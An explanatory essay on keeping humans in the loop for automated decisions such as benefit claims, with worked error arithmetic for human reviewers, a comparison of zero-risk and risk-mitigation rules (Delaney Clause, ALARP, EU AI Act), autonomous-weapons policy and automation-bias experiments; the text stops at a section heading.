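# Keeping humans in the loop for high-stakes automated decisions: risk mitigation, zero-risk rules and the limits of human review

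## The steps of an automated decision and where a person can stand in it

An automated decision is one in which a system's output determines the outcome without a person weighing the case. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists social benefits, medical diagnoses, recruitment and credit among the areas where organisations rely on such systems. Some of these systems use machine learning and others only apply written rules quickly, but all of them get some cases wrong.

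One common safeguard is decision support, in which the system gives information or a recommendation to a person, who makes the final decision, in the hope that they will notice when the system is wrong. Lawmakers must also choose whether to forbid any system that carries a certain kind of risk or allow it once its operator has reduced that risk to an acceptable level.

Benefit claims are a useful example because the stakes are easy to see and agencies already settle many claims by machine. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims and a system assesses all of them. The agency is hypothetical, and its figures are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

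### Four steps from claim to payment

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is how much of this work the machine does.

For a claimant who rents a flat and works part-time, gathering information means collecting her application form, payslips and tenancy agreement, and perhaps pulling her tax record. Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, uses AI at this stage to sort and prepare claimants' attachments before a benefits specialist looks at them. Analysis means extracting the relevant facts from the documents, such as monthly income, rent and household size, and checking whether they agree with each other. Choosing an action means applying the eligibility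 rules to those facts to decide whether to deny the claim or award a certain amount. Carrying it out means sending the letter and starting any payment.

An agency can automate any of these steps and leave the others to staff. But a mistake in one step affects later ones, so a wage misread during analysis leads to a wrong award two steps later. In the US food-benefit programme SNAP (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program), state auditors re-examine the files for a random sample of cases, interview the households again and record where each error lay and how it arose. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses these records to simulate ways of finding mistakes before the money is paid. The causes can be ordinary. The paper's examples include a caseworker who types in the wrong wages and an agency that overlooks housing costs the household had reported.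 Somebody could find either mistake by comparing the entry with the documents.

Undisclosed income is harder to detect. If a claimant never mentions a second job, the file is unlikely to contain any trace of it, and Chohlas-Wood assumes that an AI tool reading the file cannot detect the error. A human reviewer who reads only the same file is hardly more likely to find it. Even a skilled reviewer therefore cannot catch some errors without gathering new information.

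### In the loop, on the loop and outside it

The role a person can have in deciding a benefits claim depends on how far the system takes the claim on its own. A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by default, and can step in. When humans are out of the loop, nobody handles the individual claim. These terms have long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons, but they fit a benefits office well enough.

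| What the system does | What happens to a claim | What the person does | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | The system sets out income, rent and household size, and marks conflicts between documents | Decides whether to pay, and how much | In the loop |
| Recommends | The system proposes a denial or an award | Approves or changes the proposal | In the loop |
| Decides subject to veto | The system's decision takes effect after a set time | Watches, and can stop or change the decision | On the loop |
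| Decides alone | The system issues the decision and starts or stops payment | Nothing at the time, though staff may hear an appeal or audit the results later | Outside the loop |

A system that recommends decisions can look almost identical on a caseworker's screen to one that decides subject to veto, but Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the two differ in kind. If approval is required, no decision leaves the office until someone gives it. A veto lets someone redirect a process that otherwise runs without them. At level 5 of the automation scale in Parasuraman and colleagues' paper, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, it goes ahead unless the human objects within a limited time. If half the staff are ill, a system that requires approval leaves claims piling up and claimants waiting for their money, while one that allows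 only a veto sends decisions out on schedule without anyone having looked at them.

One Dutch municipality uses a tool called Avola to apply the written law on welfare eligibility to a claimant's details, while caseworkers keep the final say. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to map how the tool fits into the city's administration. The hazards that emerged included people being denied benefits and claimants being unable to contest a wrong decision. The exercise was designed to anticipate harm, so it doesn't show how often either happens, but it suggests that people who know such systems don't think giving caseworkers the final say fully solves the problem.

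At the other extreme, Kela awards child benefit and the maternity grant with no human input. The agency automates a decision only where it considers the matter beyond dispute, and it does not use machine learning in the rules that make these decisions. About 20% of its decisions were automatic in February 2026, and a new information system is to raise the share to about 80%, according to Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), a bulletin of Finnish news in plain language. Kela can also automatically issue a proposed decision on student aid, which becomes final unless the student asks for a review.

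An agency may want a person involved only in decisions that go against the applicant. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system queue cases for human review but says it "may not reject anyone on its own". Kela's list of automated decisions, by contrast, includes denying social assistance to an applicant who has sent no bank statements, provided that nothing else about the case prevents automatic processing.

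These positions describe where a person stands in the process, but not how well that person does the job. As Baum and Laux point out, someone who clicks "approve" on every claim without exercising judgement is still in the loop. But nobody has weighed the case, so the claimant has in substance received an automated decision. Finnish law counts a decision as automated if it was concluded "without being reviewed and approved by a natural person", according to *Instructions and support*, guidance on Finland's public job-market portal, Työmarkkinatori. How much scrutiny counts as a review is a separate and difficult question.

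### Counting errors before and after review

A system can wrongly refuse or underpay a claimant who qualifies, or it can pay someone who does not qualify or pay a claimant too much. A wrongful refusal or underpayment leaves a household without money it is entitled to. An overpayment costs the public money, and it can also hurt the claimant if the agency later demands the money back.

Official statistics may combine overpayments and underpayments. The US Department of Agriculture put SNAP's payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, counting both (USDA, 2026). Because this rate is a share of dollars rather than of households that received a wrong amount, it can't be read as the chance that a given claim goes wrong.

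For the 10,000 claims, it is simpler to count each decision as either right or wrong. Two rates describe the reviewer. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. False overrides are easy to forget because people tend to think that review can only remove errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

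Write N for the number of claims, e for the system's error rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false override rate. Then:

**errors after review = N × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]**

The first term inside the brackets counts the system's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer adds.

Suppose the system gets 5% of claims wrong, and a reviewer corrects 30% of those errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs. Over 10,000 claims, the system alone makes 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 150 of them and misses 350, but also changes 190 of the 9,500 correct outputs to wrong ones. The agency ends up with 540 errors, 40 more than without a reviewer.

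The reviews would also have taken a lot of staff time. In one US state that Chohlas-Wood describes, experienced caseworkers needed just under five minutes per case to check income alone. At five minutes each, 10,000 reviews take more than 800 hours.

Even a reviewer who seems reliable, leaving 98% of correct outputs alone, can add more errors than they remove, because correct outputs in the example outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Review reduces the number of errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. With a 5% error rate and a 2% false override rate, the reviewer has to catch more than 38% of the system's errors to reduce the total.

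The same reviewer can be valuable beside a poor system and harmful beside a good one:

| System's error rate | Errors by the system alone | Errors that slip through | Errors that the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,400 | 160 | 1,560 |
| 5% | 500 | 350 | 190 | 540 |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 198 | 268 |

If the system's error rate is 1%, even a reviewer who caught all 100 of its mistakes would leave the agency worse off, because the reviewer would also wrongly override 198 correct decisions.

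The table holds the catch rate at 30% throughout, which may overstate how well review works on the better systems. Some evidence comes from face recognition, where a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and operators can tighten the software's settings to reduce such errors. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) found that human review reduced these errors significantly under a range of settings. At the strictest setting, however, reviewers' detection rate fell by more than half compared with looser ones, and the remaining errors were harder to spot. Detection also varied between algorithms with comparable overall accuracy. The catch rate therefore depends on both the reviewer and the system, so an agency that replaces its software cannot assume that the old figure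 still holds.

The formula treats a wrongful refusal and a small overpayment as equal, although an agency may reasonably care much more about one than the other. It also assumes that the reviewer sees every claim. Chohlas-Wood notes that US states generally lack the staff for that, and in that case N covers only the claims that reach a reviewer.

The real values of c and f are hard to measure. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that EU institutions define measures of oversight such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. Override frequency is easier to record, but it can mislead on its own because it counts harmful changes along with useful ones. The reviewer in the example changes 340 outputs, and 190 of those changes make a correct decision wrong. To separate good overrides from bad ones, somebody has to establish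 the right answer independently, as the SNAP auditors do when they interview households again. Without such measurements, researchers rely on assumptions. Chohlas-Wood's main simulation assumes that a reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors that an AI tool points out, and that an unaided check of one part of a file succeeds half the time.

The catch rate and the false override rate also tend to move together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which studies how people distinguish a signal from noise. In this theory, a catch is a hit and a false override is a false alarm. A reviewer who simply becomes more suspicious will catch more wrong outputs but also override more right ones. To raise the catch rate without more false overrides, the reviewer has to get better at telling wrong outputs from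 right ones, which may take better information or more time.

A reviewer can also trust the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias may see a payslip that contradicts the system's income figure and still approve the figure.

At the extreme, a reviewer who defers in this way changes nothing, so the catch rate and the false override rate are both zero. The agency then has its original 500 errors, fewer than the 540 it had with the more active reviewer, but it pays for a review that prevents none of them. Researchers have run experiments to test why people defer and whether they do it more when a system recommends a decision than when it only provides information.

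No formula can determine whether 500 wrong decisions in 10,000 is acceptable. How much risk should a rule tolerate, and how much of that risk does a human reviewer remove?

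## Zero-risk rules and rules that require risk to be reduced

A zero-risk standard forbids a product or use if it carries any risk of a given kind, whatever its benefits. A risk-mitigation standard allows the product or use once the developer has reduced the risk to a level that somebody judges acceptable. The risk that remains after safeguards is called residual risk.

A requirement to mitigate risk leaves open how far a developer must reduce it. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a list of regulatory goals from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese. A regulator may aim for zero risk, aim for an acceptable level of risk, reduce risk until the cost becomes unbearable, or weigh each reduction against its cost. Courts and standards bodies have argued for decades over how much reduction is enough, mostly for food, chemicals and medical devices, and the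 EU used some of their terms when it drafted its AI Act.

### A ban on any risk of cancer

The best-known zero-risk rule comes from American food law. In 1958 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that a new food additive was safe before they sold it. The law's Delaney Clause, named after the congressman James Delaney, added that no additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals.

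Under the clause, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse an additive if even one appropriate animal test shows that it causes cancer, even if people would eat far less of it than the animals did. The manufacturer can't offer a lower dose or a warning label as a remedy.

In the 1980s the FDA tried to allow very small risks. It approved two dyes, covered by a parallel clause, for drugs and cosmetics after estimating that their lifetime cancer risks were at most 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion. A federal appeals court overturned both approvals in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The judges held that Congress had made no exception for trivial risks, though they did not dispute that these risks were trivial.

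The clause also covered pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food, but regulators could weigh risks against benefits for residues on raw produce. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned that the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using a more dangerous old one. In 1992 another appeals court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not ignore negligible cancer risks from residues in processed food, so the agency faced having to ban uses that it considered safe enough. Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause in 1996 and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm from residues in both raw and processed food.

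The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the food colouring Red No. 3 because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

### When "safe" leaves some risk

In 1980 the US Supreme Court refused to interpret workplace-safety law as aiming for zero risk. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so it chose the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. It had not shown how much danger workers faced at the old limit.

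The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA could act only once it had found that existing exposures posed a significant risk, and it bore the burden of proof. As rough markers, Stevens said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant.

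The benzene decision still allowed strict limits, and OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987 after gathering risk estimates. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court held that Congress had told OSHA to protect workers as far as feasible, which left no place for a requirement to show that benefits exceed costs. But the benzene decision requires the regulator to estimate how likely the harm is, whereas under the Delaney Clause it is enough to know that a substance can cause cancer.

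### ALARP and gross disproportion

British safety law puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. They must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), arose after the side of an underground roadway fell on a miner and killed him. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble that a precaution would take, and may leave the precaution out only if the employer proves that this burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

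British law sets no single figure for when the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In nuclear safety, regulators have used factors between 2 and 10, depending on the size of the risk and who bears it, so an operator might have to spend up to ten times what a safety improvement is worth. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, also treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in almost all circumstances. It regards risks below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

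Suppose a benefits agency could add a safeguard that prevents 20 wrongful refusals a year, and that it puts the harm of each refusal at $2,000. The safeguard is then worth $40,000 a year. Whether the agency has to adopt it depends on the rule and the price:

| Rule | Safeguard costs $30,000 | Safeguard costs $100,000 | Safeguard costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit test | Required | Not required | Not required |
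| ALARP with a factor of 3 | Required | Required | Not required |
| AFAP, read strictly | Required | Required | Required |

Read strictly, a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" (AFAP) applies regardless of cost. An agency that has installed every possible safeguard may meet AFAP even if some risk remains, whereas a zero-risk rule would bar it from using the system unless the safeguards prevented every wrongful refusal.

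### The European dispute over medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices have had to comply with AFAP. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing these devices' risks, once treated AFAP as roughly equivalent to ALARP. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) recounts that the European Commission objected in 2010. The European version of the standard then made clear that manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible, "without there being room for economic considerations".

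The bodies that certify devices in Europe complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, since one can nearly always add another alarm, test or layer of shielding. Some consultants advised clients who wanted to consider the economic side of risk to do so in a separate document, so the cost-benefit reasoning continued but the certifier did not see it.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices softened the rule by defining AFAP as reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the ratio of benefit to risk. ISO guidance gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts or seals tissue with an electric current. Lowering its power below the effective level would reduce the danger but make the device useless, so the manufacturer need not do so. The definition does not mention the manufacturer's costs.

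Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a strict rule to reduce risk "as far as possible" (AFAP) is unworkable and makes regulation less trustworthy. Since risk reduction has to stop somewhere, firms stop at the "state of the art", which tends to mean current good industry practice. This leaves a public decision to standards committees and large companies. They give the example of Google, which announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted because it feared OpenAI would overtake it.

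Their evidence of concealment comes from trade publications and consultants' advice. It clearly shows the temptation to conceal, but nobody has counted how many manufacturers gave in to it. The argument about stopping points does not depend on such a count, because if no firm can follow a rule fully, someone must choose where to stop.

### Article 9 of the AI Act

The dispute moved to AI in April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. Article 9 sets out how developers must manage the risks of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes tools for deciding welfare eligibility, scoring credit and sifting job applications. The Commission took its wording largely from the medical-device rules but left out the softer definition of AFAP.

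The wording changed as the bill went through the EU's institutions:

| Version | How far design must reduce risk | Test for the residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "as far as possible" | "judged acceptable" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "as far as technically feasible" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" |
| Final Act, 2024 | "in as far as technically feasible" | "judged to be acceptable" |

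Parliament therefore supplied both "reasonably" and "technically feasible", but the final text kept only "technically feasible" in this part of the article. Elsewhere in the final text, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and the article covers only risks they can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information.

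A developer proves compliance mainly through testing and documents. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined in advance. It must then judge whether the risk from each hazard, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The Act gives no number for either. A developer of a benefits system could set its limit for wrongful refusals at 1% or 3%, and would have to defend the choice.

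Taken alone, "technically feasible" looks almost as strict as "as far as possible", because an extremely expensive safeguard may still be feasible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP as a compromise while the bill was being negotiated. ALARP takes cost into account but gives risk more weight, which they think suits a technology with a long tail of unlikely but very grave harms. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the finished law in line with ALARP. On his account, the Act's prohibitions correspond to ALARP's intolerable zone, and high-risk systems fall in the middle band, where a developer must keep reducing risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate.

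That reading makes the article workable, but the phrase "grossly disproportionate" does not appear in Article 9, so a court could choose a stricter or looser test. ALARP also compares the cost of a safeguard with the risk it removes, without weighing the system's risks against its benefits. Ebers, whose research had support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, complains that the Act does not weigh them either. A tool that finds tumours and a tool that calculates bonuses might have equally large residual risks, yet most people would accept more risk from the first. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so regulators have not yet had to settle the matter.

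### What a ban leaves in place

An organisation that rejects an imperfect system still has to make the decisions another way. In the benefits agency example, the system gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong. Suppose that 200 of those errors are wrongful refusals and 300 are overpayments, and that caseworkers deciding the same claims without the system make 800 errors, with 350 wrongful refusals and 450 overpayments.

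A zero-risk law would forbid any system that might refuse benefits to a household that qualifies. No system can meet that test, so the caseworkers would carry on alone. They would wrongly refuse 350 households a year, compared with 200 if the agency had used the system, so 150 more households would go without money they are entitled to.

The result depends on the invented figure for the caseworkers. If they had made only 300 errors, keeping the system out would have been the right decision. A risk-mitigation standard that compares a system with the existing process therefore needs a measured human error rate, and many organisations have never measured theirs. Driverless cars raise the same issue, since human drivers also kill people.

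Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that safeguards can also take away benefits. A speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent most road deaths but also destroy most of the value of driving. If safety requirements make a useful system too expensive to offer, the public loses its benefits, even though no accident report will record that loss.

### The appeal of zero

People may favour a ban partly because they find zero risk attractive in itself. Psychologists call this zero-risk bias, a preference for eliminating one risk over making a larger reduction in total risk.

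Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther tested for zero-risk bias in a 1993 survey on hazardous waste. Respondents read about two landfills, one causing 8 cases of cancer a year and the other 4, and ranked three cleanup plans. Two of the plans would each prevent 6 cases a year. The third would prevent only 5, but these included all 4 cases at the second landfill. 42% of respondents ranked the third plan above at least one of the others.

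The wording of a choice can produce a similar effect. In an experiment published in 1982, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein described a vaccine that would halve a person's chance of catching a disease. Some participants read that it protected half of the people who took it. Others read that the disease had two equally common strains and that the vaccine fully protected against one of them. The benefit was the same, but 40% of the first group said they would take the vaccine, compared with 57% of the second.

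These results don't establish that most people reason this way about every risk. In the landfill survey, respondents counted as showing the bias if they ranked the third plan above even one of the others, which is a weaker sign than choosing it outright. Some may also have valued something the case count leaves out, such as the relief of living near a site that is definitely clean. But the experiments do show that support for a zero-risk rule is poor evidence that the rule prevents the most harm. A ban on automated refusals removes one visible source of error entirely, just as the third plan cleaned up one landfill, but it doesn't show how many errors remain elsewhere.

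### The case for zero-risk rules

One argument for zero-risk rules is that some harm cannot be undone. An agency that wrongly refuses a claim can pay the arrears later, with interest, but it cannot give back the months the household spent in hardship, and no agency can compensate a person killed by mistake. Another argument is that risk mitigation relies on learning. Article 9 requires developers to keep reviewing a system throughout its life and to use data gathered after release. This approach works badly if the first failure is catastrophic, because it depends on society surviving early failures and correcting them.

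Another argument is that some rights should not be traded for benefits. For example, a government might score its citizens' general conduct and use the scores to decide how to treat them. People who object to such a system think the government should not be allowed to use it at all, so a lower error rate or greater administrative savings would not answer their objection. This position is hard to express in a cost-benefit test, because such tests treat every harm as something that a large enough benefit could outweigh.

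Then there are probabilities that nobody can measure. Ebers distinguishes risks, for which statistics exist, from uncertainties, for which they do not. Suppose that a system saves 10 lives a year but has some chance p of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people. On a simple count of lives, using it is worthwhile only if

**p × 100,000 < 10,**

which means a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 a year. If experts can say only that p lies somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, the calculation cannot tell a regulator what to do. The precautionary principle, which holds that regulators should err on the side of caution when a possible harm is grave and the science uncertain, fills that gap with a default. Developers have a financial interest in the optimistic end of the range, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge, and a flat ban gives them less to argue about.

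The last argument is that reducing total errors can still increase the harm to one group. In the example above, the system reduced wrongful refusals from 350 to 200. But suppose 120 of the remaining 200 fall on self-employed claimants, whose irregular earnings the software handles poorly, and caseworkers used to wrongly refuse only 40 of them. The average claimant is better off, but the self-employed are three times as likely to be refused by mistake. They have not agreed to bear that risk for everyone else's sake, and a rule based only on totals will not protect them.

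These arguments for a ban are strongest for a narrow set of uses in which the harm is grave or the use is wrong in itself. They are weak when the existing human process does the same kind of harm, because a ban then protects nobody's rights and may leave more people injured. The uneven burden on self-employed claimants is a real objection to the system, but an agency could meet it by sending their claims to caseworkers and using the software for the rest. And if nobody knows how often caseworkers make mistakes, caution is not obviously a reason to prefer them to the software.

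### Prohibitions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses both standards. Article 5 prohibits some practices outright, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of photographs to build face recognition databases, and some kinds of predictive policing. A company cannot make social scoring lawful by showing that its system is accurate or that a person checks each score.

Even these bans have exceptions. Police may not normally use face recognition to identify people in public in real time, but the Act allows it for purposes such as finding missing persons or averting a terrorist threat, if the use is necessary and proportionate. Lawmakers evidently decided that some benefits were large enough to weigh against the risks.

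In July 2026 the EU added two prohibitions, bringing the total to ten. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and they have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. A provider may not put a system on the market if it intends the system to generate such material. A general image generator is banned only if the forbidden output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has failed to install "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

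The second condition sets a risk-mitigation standard within a prohibition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of generating it. A zero-risk rule would probably have removed every capable image generator from the European market, because users keep finding ways around filters. Lawmakers kept the absolute ban for systems whose purpose is abuse, because banning those systems would sacrifice no legitimate benefit.

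### The dispute over autonomous weapons

The argument is hardest to settle when the decision is whether to kill. Autonomous weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets, without a person choosing each one. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations call for a treaty that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

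A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would work as a zero-risk rule, because no test result would exempt a weapon from it. The proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would depend more on evidence, because someone would have to decide how predictable a weapon must be. Most governments want some kind of rules. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and 3 voted against, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

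The United States has instead relied on risk mitigation. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Department of Defense summary of the 2023 version, a weapon must also have been shown to be reliable and effective under realistic conditions. The directive does not require a person to approve every strike. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon that then acts by itself.

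Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* points out that "appropriate" has lacked a clear definition in rules requiring an appropriate level of judgement. The bill it describes would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. Those requirements are measurable, whereas almost any arrangement could be said to involve an appropriate level of judgement.

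The two positions barely moved closer in 2026. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, met in Geneva in November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention works by consensus. On 21 November the states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they left open whether it would be binding.

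President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to update the American directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon has also begun to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In its targeting doctrine, revised in April, it already envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Such systems would move the person from in the loop to on the loop, in the terms used for benefit claims.

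Better evidence could settle part of the disagreement. If trials showed that a weapon hit fewer civilians than human soldiers would in the same conditions, someone who objects only to its errors should change their mind, but someone who believes a machine should never select a human being to kill would have no reason to. The evidence would also be hard to gather, because an enemy will try to deceive the sensors in ways that no trial included.

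### Human review as one safeguard among several

Under a risk-mitigation standard, a developer has to show what human review contributes, as with any other safeguard. Under Article 9, the developer should first eliminate or reduce a risk through design as far as technically feasible, then control what it cannot eliminate, and give the people who use the system information and, where appropriate, training. Article 14 separately requires human oversight, which does not replace these measures.

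The benefits agency has many other options. Its software could reject illegible payslips, compare declared wages with tax records, or hold any claim with conflicting documents. The agency could also continue an existing payment until it has heard an appeal. Some of these measures prevent errors and others limit the damage. A reviewer mostly acts only after an error has appeared on the screen.

The number of errors also depends on which decisions the reviewer checks. Suppose the system refuses 1,500 of the 10,000 claims, including the 200 it refuses wrongly, and a person reviews only the refusals. With the same catch rate of 30% and false override rate of 2%, the reviewer corrects 60 wrongful refusals and turns 26 correct refusals into mistaken payments. Total errors fall from 500 to 466, whereas they rose to 540 when the same reviewer checked all 10,000 claims. The narrower review does better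 because wrong outputs are much more common among the refusals, and it takes less than a sixth of the staff time. But 140 households still receive a wrongful refusal, which is part of the residual risk that somebody has to judge acceptable.

Suppose an automatic check removes half of a system's errors and a reviewer normally catches 30% of errors. Together they will let through 35% of the original errors only if the reviewer does equally well on the errors the check missed. Those may be the subtle ones, as they were in the face recognition experiment described earlier. An agency that cites human review as proof of low residual risk therefore needs a catch rate measured on the errors that reach its reviewers. That rate may also depend on whether the system gives reviewers only the facts of a case or a proposed answer as well.

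## Informing or recommending: what happens when the system is wrong

A benefits system can show a caseworker only the facts of a claim, or it can add a proposed answer such as "refuse". In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a model to help designers make this choice. Designers first consider how automating a step would affect the person, for example by making them complacent, and then how reliable the system is and how much harm a bad decision would do. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted extensive automation of gathering and analysing information, but advised keeping automation low for high-risk decisions as long as the system is imperfect.

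A caseworker who sees only the facts has to reason her way to a decision, and may notice that something doesn't fit. If the system already recommends refusal, she can agree without doing that reasoning. This saves effort when the system is right, but when it is wrong, there may be nobody who has thought the case through.

According to research summarised in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), tools that gather and analyse information can help people do better than they would alone, even if the tools are right only about 70% of the time. The value of a tool that recommends decisions depends more on whether people trust it as much as it deserves, because they must either accept or reject its recommendation.

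### Pilots in icing conditions

In a study published in 2001, Sarter and Schroeder used a flight simulator to compare the two kinds of aid for pilots dealing with ice. Ice changes how an aircraft handles, and pilots can't see ice on the tail from the cockpit. The correct response depends on where the ice is. If the wing stalls, the pilot should lower the nose and add power, but if the tail stalls, the pilot should do nearly the opposite.

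The experiment had 27 pilots in three groups of nine. One group flew without an aid. Another had a status display, which described the icing and left the response to the pilot. The third had a command display, which told the pilot how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the icing condition was familiar, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

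When the aid was accurate, both displays helped pilots handle the ice better. When it was inaccurate, pilots performed worse than those with no aid. The drop was especially large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk settings unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid.

Status displays reduced the harm from the system's errors but did not eliminate it. A pilot who is wrong about where the ice is on the aircraft can reason well and still choose the wrong response. With only nine pilots in each group, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

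### What happens as automation increases

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, including the experiment with the pilots. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later steps of a task or did more of the work within a step.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. It then calculated Kendall's tau (τ), a measure of how closely two rankings agree. A τ of +1 means the outcome rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

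| Outcome | Experiments that measured it | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +.509 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −.337 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −.294 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −.242 |

More automation generally improved performance under normal conditions and worsened it when people suddenly had to take the task back. The team called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. These figures measure how consistently the experiments pointed in one direction, not how much worse people performed.

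Onnasch and colleagues then looked separately at six experiments in which the more automated system selected actions as well as analysing information. The trade-off was much stronger there, with a τ of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 after failure. They concluded that harm is most likely once a system begins to select actions. Their explanation is that people keep better track of a situation when they choose the actions themselves.

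The −.90 warrants some caution because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and Manzey co-authored both. The team also identified this boundary while searching the results for factors that might explain them, so it is a promising but unconfirmed hypothesis.

In these experiments, failure meant that the automation broke down completely and participants had to do the task by hand. A benefits system that misreads a payslip keeps running and produces a refusal that looks like any other, so nothing alerts the caseworker. The meta-analysis covers that kind of error only indirectly, by treating people who followed wrong advice as having lost awareness of the situation. The pilot experiment is closer to the benefits case.

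### Tests with newer AI

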